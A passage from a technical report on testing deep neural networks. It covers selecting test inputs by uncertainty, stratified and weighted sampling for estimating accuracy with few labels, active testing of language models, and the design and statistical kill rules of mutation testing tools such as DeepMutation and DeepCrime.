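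The two-class proof implies that the four softmax scores rank the IMDB reviews in the same order, so they should select the same inputs, apart from ties. Yet the measured gains on ordinary reviews ranged from 0.17 points for DeepGini to 0.29 for the top-value score. These differences must come almost entirely from chance in retraining, so gaps of a tenth of a point between other methods probably mean little.

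Other papers report larger gains. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* reports an improvement of up to 80% over random selection and surprise on one dataset and 29% on another. *RobOT*, which chooses inputs by their expected effect on robustness to adversarial examples, reports 50.65% more improvement than DeepGini. These figures are relative, so they can be large even when the absolute gain is small.

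Retraining on selected inputs can also lower accuracy. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 methods of selecting between 50 and 200 inputs for retraining networks on several tasks. For a driving network facing adversarial images, adding the selected inputs to the original training data raised the accuracy measure by an average of 27 to 29 points. For a network that detects malicious Android apps, the same procedure lowered accuracy on a test set that included apps from 2018, by an average of 3.18 points with 50 inputs and 5.14 points with 200. A team should therefore keep some labelled inputs out of retraining and use them to check that the new network is better.

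### Networks without a softmax output

Testers sometimes cannot see a network's softmax output, for example when another company runs the network. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) train a substitute network to imitate the original and rank inputs by how easily small changes to the substitute alter its answers.

Some networks output a number instead of a class. A driving network, for example, may output a steering angle of 4 degrees without indicating how close it came to outputting 10. Five of the 15 methods in the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, including DeepGini and entropy, could not handle this task. Monte Carlo dropout still works in principle, using the spread of the angles over many runs as the score. Forms of surprise that do not need classes also work in principle. The tester also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. Zhang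 and colleagues counted the errors above each of several limits between 0 and 25 degrees, and averaged the counts.

Ranking inputs by uncertainty is harder in robot control because uncertainty changes during an attempt. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs a long series of small movements. Some of these models choose each movement from a fixed list of tokens, so a tester can compute the entropy of every choice. Testers usually then average the entropy over the whole attempt. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) argues that averaging hides the moments that matter, because a failing robot's uncertainty may be low except for a brief spike just before it drops the cup.

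Suppose an attempt has 100 steps, with an uncertainty of 0.9 for five steps in a row and 0.1 for the rest. The average is 0.14, lower than for a harmless attempt that stays at 0.2. Taking the highest value over short windows instead gives scores of 0.9 and 0.2. The maximum can cause false alarms, since successful attempts also have short uncertain stretches. The proposed method therefore gives more weight to moments when the robot's movements oscillate rapidly, and to the directions of movement that matter most. It predicted failures substantially better than earlier methods on LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks.

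Other robot models output movements as continuous numbers, without any probabilities. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLAMotor*, look up the training situations most similar to the new one and compare the robot's planned action â with the expert's action aⱼ in each. The comparison gives a support score:

S = Σ wⱼ exp(−‖â − aⱼ‖²/γ) / Σ wⱼ

The weight wⱼ is larger for more similar situations, and γ sets how quickly support falls as the planned and expert actions diverge. Uncertainty is −ln S, apart from a tiny constant that prevents ln 0. Suppose γ is 1, the planned action is 0.5, and two equally similar situations have expert actions of 0.5 and 1.5. Then S is (1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.68, and uncertainty is 0.38. If both expert actions were 1.5, S would be 0.37 and uncertainty would be 1.

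The score measures disagreement with the experts in the nearest situations, however far away those are, so it is not quite the measure of distance from the training data that Liao and colleagues describe. Each weight is an exponential function of distance, so moving all the similar situations further away by the same amount shrinks every weight by the same factor, which cancels. A robot in a completely strange scene could therefore get a low uncertainty score if its action happened to match the experts' actions.

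After ranking the tests, VLAMotor removes those that lie close to one another and replaces them with the next most uncertain ones. It was compared with VLATest, which generates scenes at random. The robot failed on 723 of 800 selected tests (90.38%), against 669 of 800 random ones (83.62%). Random tests already failed so often that no method could have improved the rate by much. The selected tests also covered a wider range of robot movements, 82.68% against 63.75% on VLATest's own measure, which matters more when most tests fail anyway. Selection saves simulation time rather than labelling effort, because the simulator automatically checks whether the cup ended up on the plate.

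## Choosing inputs to find failures or to estimate accuracy

A team that labels the 500 most uncertain of its 10,000 photographs will find many failures, but it cannot use those labels directly to estimate the network's accuracy. The selected photographs are harder than average, so the network will look worse than it is. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, defines the two goals separately. In fault detection, the tester wants the subset of a given size on which the network is least accurate. In performance estimation, the tester wants a subset on which the network's accuracy is as close as possible to its accuracy on the whole pool. A perfect subset for fault detection would contain only failures, so the network's accuracy on it would be zero.

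### Spending 100 labels

Suppose a team has 1,000 unlabelled inputs and the network fails on 100 of them, so its accuracy is 90%. The team does not know this, but it can sort the inputs by the network's uncertainty. Of the failures, 80 are among the 200 most uncertain inputs and 20 are among the other 800, so the failure rate is 40% in the uncertain group and 2.5% in the rest.

If the team labels 100 inputs drawn at random from the uncertain group, it will find about 40 failures and measure an accuracy of about 60%, which is 30 points below the accuracy on the whole pool. If it draws the 100 inputs at random from the whole pool, its accuracy estimate will be right on average, but it will find only about 10 failures.

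The team could instead label 50 inputs from each group, which yields about 20 failures from the uncertain group and one from the rest. The raw accuracy of about 79% is still wrong, because uncertain inputs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the pool. The team can correct this by weighting each group's failure rate by the size of the group:

0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 8% + 2% = 10%

The estimated accuracy is 90%, and the team has found 21 failures. Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and the groups are strata. If group h contains N_h of the N inputs, and the team finds f_h failures among n_h labels from that group, the estimated failure rate is

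Σ (N_h/N) × (f_h/n_h)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the team might have drawn equals the true failure rate. Within each group the draw is random, so the sample's failure rate equals the group's on average, and the weighted group rates add up to the overall rate. This holds even if the uncertainty score is useless. The groups would then have similar failure rates, and the estimate would be somewhat less precise than one from a plain random sample, because the larger group gets only half of the labels. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the team takes the 50 most uncertain inputs in each group instead of drawing at random, or if it takes none from one group.

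A single unbiased estimate can still be far off. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give the variance of the stratified estimate, which one can write as

Σ (N_h/N)² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h) × S_h²

Here S_h² is the variance of the outcomes in group h, counting a failure as 1 and a correct answer as 0. It is about 0.24 in the uncertain group and 0.024 in the rest. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. For the example, it gives:

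| Labels from the uncertain group / the rest | Failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 36 | 4.0 points |
| 50 / 50 | 21 | 2.1 points |
| 44 / 56 | 19 | 2.1 points |
| 20 / 80 | 10 | 2.5 points |
| 100 from the whole pool | 10 | 2.8 points |

Splitting the labels evenly is better than plain random sampling for both finding failures and estimating accuracy. The two goals conflict when the team favours finding failures more heavily. With a 90/10 split it finds 36 failures, but each failure among the ten inputs labelled from the large group raises the estimated failure rate by 8 points.

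The 44/56 split has the smallest standard error. It follows Neyman allocation, which makes n_h proportional to N_h × S_h, so large groups and groups with mixed outcomes get more labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a group that is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong needs few labels. The team has to estimate S_h from the scores or a small trial sample, because S_h depends on labels it has not yet collected.

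### Unequal probabilities

Instead of forming groups, a tester can give every input its own chance of selection, for example in proportion to its uncertainty score. If the tester makes n draws and input i has probability πᵢ on each draw, the estimated failure rate is

(1/(nN)) × Σ zᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the draws and zᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of the 200 uncertain inputs is four times as likely to come up as each of the others. The probabilities are then 1/400 and 1/1,600. With 100 draws, a failure from the uncertain group adds 0.4 points to the estimate and a failure from the rest adds 1.6. The team can expect 20 of the former and 1.25 of the latter, which again gives 8% + 2% = 10%.

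The estimate is unbiased because the selection probabilities cancel. Each draw selects input i with probability πᵢ, and the input then contributes zᵢ/(Nπᵢ), so its expected contribution is zᵢ/N whatever the value of πᵢ. This only requires that every input that might fail has a nonzero chance of selection.

Confident errors can make such an estimate very unstable. Suppose the score is one minus the top softmax output and averages 0.1 over the 1,000 inputs. A wrong answer with an output of 0.999 has a score of 0.001, so each draw selects it with probability 0.00001. If it comes up once in 100 draws, it alone adds 100 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. This happens in only about one test in a thousand, so the average over many tests remains correct, but a team that runs only one test could get an estimate that is far off.

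### Evidence from image classifiers

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight ways of sampling on nine image classifiers, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They guided the sampling with the top softmax output (confidence) or with one of two surprise scores, LSA and DSA. With 200 labels and confidence as the guide, four of the methods found these average numbers of failures:

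| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Unequal probabilities | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

DeepEST, from an earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021), aims to estimate accuracy and find many failures with one set of tests. It chooses inputs one at a time, some at random and others with a preference for high scores, then corrects the accuracy estimate for the uneven selection. It found the most failures in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and score, but its accuracy estimates were among the worst.

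A two-stage method that picks a group with unequal probabilities and then an input from that group at random was also a poor estimator. Its estimates jumped whenever the sample included a failure on which the model had high confidence. In three cases it was more accurate with 50 labels than with 800, which suggests that a few such failures dominated the results.

Stratified sampling was among the three best methods in 22 of 24 comparisons of accuracy estimates, but this ranking overstates its advantage because most of the methods, including random sampling, did not differ significantly. The more useful result is that sampling with unequal probabilities found nearly five times as many failures as random sampling on MNIST, with estimates of similar quality. On CIFAR-100, however, random and stratified sampling gave significantly better estimates than sampling with unequal probabilities when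 confidence guided the selection.

The best score also depended on the goal. Using confidence found the most failures in 243 of 270 configurations, while using DSA gave the most accurate estimates more often than using the other two scores. Guerriero and colleagues used LSA for two networks that predict steering angles and have no softmax output. For each network, sampling with unequal probabilities found about 32 predictions per 200 labels that were wrong by at least 12.5 degrees, while random sampling found 18 for one network and 10 for the other.

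### A replication on language models for code

Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, examined whether these findings hold for language models that classify program code. They used 17 fine-tuned models on three tasks:

- Clone detection is deciding whether two pieces of code do the same job (three models, 415,416 inputs).
- Vulnerability detection is deciding whether a piece of C code has a security flaw (five models, 2,732 inputs).
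- Technical debt detection is recognising shortcuts and design problems that make code hard to maintain (nine models, 1,255 inputs).

The study used four uncertainty scores (confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini) and three surprise scores (LSA, DSA and MDSA) as features. It combined each feature with 12 sampling strategies, six from earlier work on neural networks and six from the statistical literature. It also included random sampling, which needs no feature. With 30 repetitions, this came to 43,350 runs for each labelling budget.

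The table shows results for 200 labels. The error is the root mean squared error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, and each range covers the seven features.

| Strategy | Clones: error | Clones: failures | Debt: error | Debt: failures | Vulnerabilities: error | Vulnerabilities: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 80 | 3.4 | 77 |
| K-centre strata | 1.9–2.3 | 39–42 | 2.1–3.0 | 79–80 | 2.8–3.3 | 76–77 |
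| Unequal probabilities | 2.2–2.7 | 41–48 | 3.0–3.5 | 85–89 | 3.1–3.9 | 75–84 |
| DeepEST | 4.9–5.9 | 63–88 | 4.9–8.8 | 84–119 | 8.4–9.6 | 71–95 |
| RHC sampling | 8.5–11.3 | 71–97 | 6.1–13.2 | 84–119 | 12.5–16.7 | 68–94 |

The k-centre strategy picks centres whose chosen scores are far apart, assigns every input to the nearest centre, and samples at random within each group. K-centre and a similar strategy, D²Strat, gave the best accuracy estimates overall, but they found no more failures than random sampling. RHC sampling divides the pool into random groups and draws one input from each, favouring high scores. RHC and DeepEST found the most failures overall, but their accuracy estimates had much larger errors than those from random sampling.

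The gains in estimation are modest but useful. The error of random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0 points would take about 310 random labels instead of 200. On the vulnerability task, k-centre selection has a typical error of 3.2 points and needs only about 25 fewer labels than random sampling would for the same error.

Over all budgets from 50 to 800 labels, margin and confidence were the best features for finding failures, while the surprise scores LSA and MDSA were the best for estimating accuracy. Asgari and colleagues suggest that surprise scores are steadier because they reflect unusual structure or meaning in code even when the model is confident. The correcting weights probably matter too, because uncertainty scores can be close to zero for confident answers, and dividing by a tiny probability makes an estimate unstable.

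The results also vary by task. On vulnerabilities, DeepEST found about 95 failures with any of the four uncertainty scores but only 71 to 77 with surprise scores, no better than random sampling. On technical debt, it found 119 with DSA and 102 with confidence. Systematic sampling guided by DSA beat random sampling at both goals on clones, finding 58 failures with an error of 1.9 points. But its error was 9.3 points on technical debt and 11.5 on vulnerabilities, so a team that chose it for its clone results would have gotten poor accuracy estimates on the other two tasks.

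According to the paper's introduction, strategies based on statistical sampling do not systematically trade finding failures against estimating accuracy, but according to its conclusion, different strategies suit the two goals. The results support the conclusion. The strategies that found the most failures usually had large errors in their accuracy estimates, and the best estimators found about as many failures as random sampling.

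The ranking of individual strategies is less certain. The expected number of failures in a sample is the sum of the failing inputs' chances of selection, whatever procedure draws the sample. Systematic and pivotal sampling, as the paper describes them, use essentially the same chances, so they should find about the same number of failures, but with DSA on clones they found 58 and 22. RHC sampling and plain unequal probabilities should also hardly differ when drawing 200 inputs from over 400,000. Guided by confidence, they found 70.6 and 69.8 failures on MNIST in *DeepSample*, but 83 and 44 on clones in the replication. Some of the programs probably do something the descriptions leave out.

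Computing the features took about two and a half minutes per 1,000 inputs, nearly all of it spent running the models. This is little time compared with labeling the inputs if the labels require an expert.

### Why generated text is harder

All the models above choose from a fixed set of labels. A model that writes text produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a softmax output over its vocabulary at each step. The obvious uncertainty score is the average entropy of these outputs across the answer.

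However, the same answer can have many wordings. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and it answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. Token-level entropy is high because the first word varies, even though all ten answers mean the same thing. Treating each wording as a separate class would give an entropy of 1.09.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, removes this effect by grouping answers with the same meaning. If P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c, then

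SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

In the example, all ten answers belong to one group, so semantic entropy is 0. If eight answers meant Paris and two meant Lyon, it would be −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. For multiple-choice questions, a program can extract the chosen option from each answer and count. For longer answers, a person or a program has to judge which ones mean the same thing. Semantic entropy does not detect confident errors, since a model that answers "Lyon" ten times also has a semantic entropy of 0.

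### Active testing of language models

In machine learning, choosing test inputs to estimate a model's performance with few labels is called active testing. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, predict the correct labels with a second, often smaller model called the surrogate. They give it some labelled examples in its prompt and do not train it further. They are more likely to select an input if the surrogate's predictions imply a high loss for the model under test, which usually means that the two models disagree.

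They correct for the uneven selection with an estimator called LURE, which multiplies the loss on the m-th selected input by

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1)

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the number of labels, and q_m is the probability that the method picked that input from the N − m + 1 still available. If all the available inputs were equally likely to be picked, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. If the input had half that probability, the weight is nearly 2 when M is small compared with N.

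On four text classification tasks, LURE's error was typically 32% lower than random sampling's. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model with 70 billion. The method did badly only when a large surrogate was used to test a large model on sentences from film reviews, because some labels were wrong. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 inputs with the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared after they filtered out high-loss inputs more strictly. A likely explanation is that both models gave the right answer a high probability, so the mislabelled inputs had little chance of selection. When one was selected, its wrong label produced a large loss, which the estimator multiplied by a large weight.

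In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) tried to extend LURE to models that write out their answers. They first guided it with average token entropy, but it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the effect of paraphrases and to the overconfidence of current models, which keeps most entropies in a narrow range near zero.

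Replacing token entropy with semantic entropy did not help, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the weights on the sampled inputs were making the estimate unstable. The surrogate sometimes has low uncertainty on inputs where the model under test has high uncertainty. These inputs are unlikely to be selected, so they get large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. This mismatch is systematic, so a better measure of the surrogate's uncertainty does not by itself stabilize the estimate.

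Their replacement is a stratified estimate, in which no input's weight depends on its individual score:

1. The surrogate answers every question ten times. The tester computes the semantic entropy of the answers and their self-consistency, which is the share of the ten that agree with the most common answer.
2. Questions with zero semantic entropy form one group. The tester divides the others into four groups of equal size, from low to high semantic entropy.
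3. If p_h is the average self-consistency in group h, the group's share of the labels is proportional to N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75).
4. The tester draws questions at random within each group, obtains labels for them, and weights each group's average loss by the size of the group.

Step 3 uses the square root in place of the unknown S_h of Neyman allocation. It may be a poor estimate, because p_h is the surrogate's agreement with itself and not the accuracy of the model under test. The method limits the effect of a poor estimate. The square root lies between 0 and 0.5, so the bracket lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another.

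With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random sampling, which lowers the typical error by about 15%. On MMLU-Redux, a collection of 3,000 questions on academic subjects, 144 labels chosen by the method gave the same precision as 200 chosen at random. On the other three benchmarks, the method needed 266 labels instead of 340, 22 instead of 30, and 68 instead of 80. Across the four benchmarks, it needed an average of 22.9% fewer labels.

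Simulation noise limits the precision of the comparison with the best possible allocation. On MMLU-Redux with 100 labels, the method's mean squared error was 80.7% of random sampling's, while the figure for the optimum, Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations, was 85.7%. No allocation over the same groups should beat the optimum by that much, so the noise must amount to several percentage points. Averaged over five budgets, the figures were 83.7% for the method, 82.8% for the optimum and 91.4% for allocation by group size alone.

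All four benchmarks have answers that a program can extract and check, so the method's value for summaries or essays is unknown. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also notes that the label budget doesn't count the surrogate's answers. Generating ten answers to each of 3,000 questions produces 30,000 answers, and this is worthwhile only if the surrogate is cheap to run and the labels are expensive.

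### When confidence misdirects the labels

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) tested a bolder use of Neyman allocation. The data included 19 question-answering systems with 1,000 answers each. People had judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer, and an automatic judge had scored the same answers. The researchers divided each system's answers into ten groups by score, then compared distributing 250 human labels by group size with giving more labels to groups where the automatic scores implied mixed outcomes.

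The second method lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one system. In that system's highest-scoring group, the automatic judge rated the answers as almost certainly supported by the evidence, but people agreed only 77% of the time. The method cut the group's labels from 25 to 5, which, by the variance formula above, multiplies the group's contribution to the variance by more than six.

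Making the automatic judge's probabilities less extreme before allocating the labels reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations, and making them more extreme increased it in 26. The constant of 0.75 in the May method has a similar moderating effect. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with groups based on scores and allocating labels by group size. On three other datasets, where people compared pairs of answers, this simple method reduced mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with sampling without score groups. Using the scores again in a linear correction of the final estimate reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5%, even with the best possible coefficients.

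A team can also estimate S_h from a small trial sample, but the estimate can be badly wrong when failures are rare. In the earlier example, five labels from the group with a 2.5% failure rate will contain no failures 88% of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, so a simple program would request no more labels from that group, even though it contains 80% of the inputs. In experiments by Morikawa and colleagues, methods that relied on small trial samples sometimes had errors more than ten times as large as they should have been.

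Their method, TS-Neyman, chooses inputs to label one at a time. Before each choice, it randomly draws a plausible variance for each group from a distribution that is wide when the group has few labels, so a group with no failures so far still gets a label occasionally. On online comments grouped by model confidence, its mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal numbers of labels per group.

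Trial samples can also make a reported margin of error unreliable. The trial labels influence which inputs the team labels next, so including them in the final average can bias it. When Liu, Zou and colleagues pooled the trial and later labels for the question-answering systems, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

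## How mutants are made and when they count as killed

A team can use labels to measure how often its network fails, but labels don't show whether the test set would reveal a mistake in the training data or the training program. In mutation testing, the tester checks this by planting a mistake and looking for a change in the test results. This was simple for the age check, because `age >= 18` and `age > 18` give different results only at 18, so testing that age kills the mutant. With a neural network, the tester has to choose where to plant the mistake and decide what counts as a change in behaviour, since two trainings of the same code already produce networks that behave differently.

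### Two places to plant a fault

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described the two ways of making mutants that later tools use. To make a pre-training mutant, the tester changes a copy of the training data or the training program, for example by deleting some of the images, and then runs the whole training again. To make a post-training mutant, the tester changes the trained network directly, for example by altering some weights or removing a layer, and can then test it immediately.

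The neuron from the start of this report has weights 0.8 and −0.6, so for incoming numbers of 1 and 0.5 it passes on 0.5. If the tester swaps the two weights, the sum becomes −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. If the tester instead raises the first weight to 0.9, the neuron passes on 0.6. In both cases the tester knows exactly which numbers changed. In a pre-training mutant, all the weights may differ from the original's, and part of the difference comes from the randomness of training.

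These are some typical operators:

| Operator | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** | | |
| Change labels | Mark 10% of the cats as dogs | DeepMutation, DeepCrime |
| Remove data | Delete a quarter of the training images | DeepMutation, DeepCrime |
| Make classes overlap | Copy the images of one class and give the copies another label | DeepCrime |
| Remove a layer | Leave out one line of the training program | DeepMutation |
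| Remove an activation function | Pass on the sums of one layer without applying ReLU | DeepMutation, DeepCrime |
| Change the loss function | Use the squared error instead of −ln p | DeepCrime |
| Lower the learning rate | Use 0.001 instead of 0.01 | DeepCrime |
| **Post-training** | | |
| Add noise to weights | Change a weight from 0.80 to 0.83 | DeepMutation, DeepMutation++ |
| Shuffle weights | Swap a neuron's weights of 0.8 and −0.6 | DeepMutation, DeepMutation++ |
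| Block a neuron | Replace its output with zero | DeepMutation, DeepMutation++ |
| Invert a neuron | Turn its sum of 0.5 into −0.5 before applying ReLU | DeepMutation, DeepMutation++ |
| Change a bias | Alter the constant that a neuron adds to its sum | MuNN |

DeepMutation has eight operators of each kind. MuNN, which appeared in the same year, has five, all post-training. Panichella and Liem (2021) point out in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* that these partly overlap with DeepMutation's. For example, adding noise to a weight is one way to carry out MuNN's "change weight value". DeepMutation++ kept the eight post-training operators and added nine for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step.

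Post-training operators also involve chance, because the tool usually picks at random which weights or neurons to change. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, found that existing tools often produced unstable mutants. The same operator could have different effects when they applied it twice, or to two trainings of the same network. Their own tool has just two operators, which inhibit weights or neurons, and automatically checks whether the mutants are stable. *TensorMutation* (2026) proposes learning the changes to the weights.

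### Operators taken from real faults

Ma and colleagues say that they wanted their operators to produce a range of changed networks for comparing test sets, not to imitate human mistakes directly. In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) instead derived their operators from faults that developers had reported.

The 35 operators come from three collections of real faults. The taxonomy of 92 fault types described earlier produced 27 of them. Two researchers read the reports behind each type and left out faults that always crash the program, because any test would reveal those. For each remaining fault, they wrote a short description and proposed an operator to imitate it. They also classified 49 labels from the taxonomy study's interviews, agreeing on 42 before discussing the rest. The other two collections added five and three operators.

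The DeepCrime tool implements 24 of the 35 operators, all of them pre-training operators. The others are harder to automate, partly because changing one part of a network can force changes elsewhere. Each mutant contains a single change, but real faults often involve several. Jahangirova and colleagues note that a program in a fault collection may have both the wrong loss function and the wrong activation function, for example. A tester could imitate such a fault by applying DeepCrime several times.

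Most operators have a setting, such as the percentage of images to delete, and its value can matter as much as the choice of operator. Almost any test set will reveal the damage if the tester deletes 99% of the training images, but probably none will if the tester deletes only one image. Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, tried 20 operators from DeepMutation and MuNN with a range of settings. They judged 17 potentially useful if the tester chooses the settings carefully.

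### Counting the classes that a test set kills

In ordinary mutation testing, a test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program. Ma and colleagues began with the same idea, using only the test inputs that the original network classified correctly. A test set killed a mutant if the mutant misclassified at least one of these inputs.

With thousands of test images, nearly every mutant will misclassify at least one, so nearly every test set would get a perfect score. Ma and colleagues therefore counted classes. A test set kills class c of a mutant if it contains an image that the original correctly assigns to c and the mutant does not. The mutation score is

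(killed classes, added up over all mutants) / (number of mutants × number of classes)

Suppose a network has ten classes and the tester makes two mutants. If the test set kills three classes of the first mutant and seven of the second, the score is 10/20, or 50%. Ma and colleagues also reported the average error rate, which is the share of the remaining inputs that a mutant misclassifies, averaged over the mutants. They discarded mutants with an error rate above 20%, because these differed too much from the original.

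One experiment checked whether the score reflects the quality of a test set by comparing balanced test sets with lopsided ones of the same size, in which about 80% of the images came from one class. The balanced sets had higher mutation scores on all three networks, for both kinds of mutant. The formula nearly guarantees this result, because a lopsided set of 1,000 images has only about 22 images for each of the other nine classes and so has fewer chances to kill those classes. A tester could also find the imbalance by counting the labels.

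The balanced sets also had a higher average error rate in all 12 comparisons, which is harder to explain. If the tester picks the dominant class at random, the two kinds of test set should have the same error rate on average. The 20% limit may be responsible. A mutant that misclassifies one whole class has an error rate of about 10% on a balanced set, so it stays in the average, but its error rate is about 80% on a set dominated by that class, so it is excluded.

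### Why retraining can kill the original

Jahangirova and Tonella objected that DeepMutation's rule can "kill" a network that has no planted fault. Training the unchanged program a second time produces a network that misclassifies some images the first one got right. The rule then counts at least one class as killed, even though the two programs are identical. MuNN has a similar problem because it measures the change in accuracy but sets no threshold for counting a mutant as killed.

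One of DeepMutation's operators shuffles the training data before training. Many training programs already do this, so the mutant may differ from the original only as much as any two training runs differ from each other.

The objection applies mainly to pre-training mutants. A post-training mutant has the same weights as the original except where the tester changed them, so any new mistake must come from the change. But the result holds for only that trained network. Blocking neuron 12, for example, may matter in that network but hardly at all after retraining.

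### The statistical rule

Jahangirova and Tonella proposed training both the original program and the mutant many times and comparing the results. In their experiments, they pooled the data, repeatedly split it at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a copy of the program on each split. They then applied the mutation operator to every copy and compared the accuracies of the originals with those of the mutants.

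DeepCrime uses the same principle with a fixed test set. It trains the original and the mutant 20 times each and measures the accuracy of all 40 networks. The test set kills the mutant if the results meet two conditions:

- The p-value is below 0.05. This is the probability of finding a difference at least as large if the mutation had no effect. DeepCrime computes it with a generalised linear model, which for two groups and normally distributed errors amounts to a t-test.
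- The effect size, Cohen's d, is at least 0.5. This is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

Jahangirova and Tonella's original rule also used 20 trainings and a p-value below 0.05, but it required only a non-negligible effect size.

A small example with five trainings of each version shows how this works. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

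| | Training 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Mutant | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 |

The standard deviation is 0.32 in both rows, so d is 0.6/0.32, or about 1.9. The p-value is about 0.02. Both conditions hold, so the test set kills the mutant. A tester who trained the original and the mutant only once each could have reached the wrong conclusion, because the best mutant is more accurate than the worst original.

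Suppose another team repeats the experiment with new training runs. Its originals happen to average 97.2% and its mutants 97.0%, with the same standard deviation. Then d is about 0.6, which is still above the limit, but the p-value is about 0.35, so the mutant survives even though the code, the data and the test set haven't changed.

With 20 trainings of each version, the condition on the effect size is redundant. In a t-test with two groups of n, the test statistic is t = d × √(n/2), where d is the effect size. For 40 networks, t must be at least 2.02 to give a p-value below 0.05, so d must be at least 0.64, which is already above the limit of 0.5. That limit would matter only with more than about 30 trainings of each version.

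A large effect size can also correspond to a tiny difference in accuracy, because the rule measures the difference relative to the variation between trainings. The MNIST network used to test DeepCrime has an accuracy of about 99.15%, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. For this network, an effect size of 0.64 is a difference of about 0.04 points, or four images in 10,000. A mutant can therefore count as killed even if the damage is far too small for users to notice.

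### DeepCrime's mutation score

Many of DeepCrime's operators can introduce a fault of any size within a range, so the tool searches for the smallest fault that produces a mutant the test set kills. For the operator that deletes training data, it first deletes 99% of the data. If the test set kills that mutant, it tries 49.5%, then about 25% or 74% depending on the result, and keeps halving the range until it is narrow enough.

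It does the same with the training data in place of the test set. The training data serve as the reference because a network should be most sensitive to the inputs from which it learned. The mutation score for the operator is

(settings that both the test set and the training data kill) / (settings that the training data kill)

Suppose the training data kill every mutant with at least 5% of the data deleted, while the test set kills only those with at least 25% deleted. The range ends at 99%, so the score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5) = 74/94, or 0.79. The test set's overall score is the average over all operators.

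This definition also helps with equivalent mutants. If even the training data cannot kill a mutant, DeepCrime treats it as probably equivalent to the original and leaves it out of the count. However, the score does not increase when a test set is more sensitive than the training data. If the test set killed the mutant with 3% of the data deleted, the score would still be 1.

The binary search assumes that a mutant with a larger fault is always easier to kill. This is plausible on average, but random differences between training runs can make a mutant with a larger fault harder to kill than one with a smaller fault.

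### Verdicts that depend on the set of trainings

Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, found such a reversal in DeepCrime's data. When they applied DeepCrime's rule to the trained MNIST networks that its creators had published, the test set killed the mutant with 9.29% of the training data deleted but not the one with 12.38%.

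To find out how often this could happen, they trained the original and each of five mutants 200 times. They then drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random, applied DeepCrime's rule and repeated this many times. They also compared the original with itself, using two separate groups of trainings. The test set never changed. The share of comparisons in which it killed the mutant was:

| Training data deleted | Killed |
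|---|---|
| None (the original) | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The 6% for the unchanged network is unsurprising because a significance test with a limit of 0.05 should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. The middle rows are more worrying because two teams that each test the mutant with 9.29% of the data deleted will disagree about half the time. More training runs would make the verdicts more consistent, but mutants close to the limit would remain unpredictable.

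Tambon and colleagues propose reporting a probability that the test set kills the mutant. Their method works as follows:

1. The tester draws 20 originals and 20 mutants from the available trainings, applies DeepCrime's rule, and repeats this 100 times.
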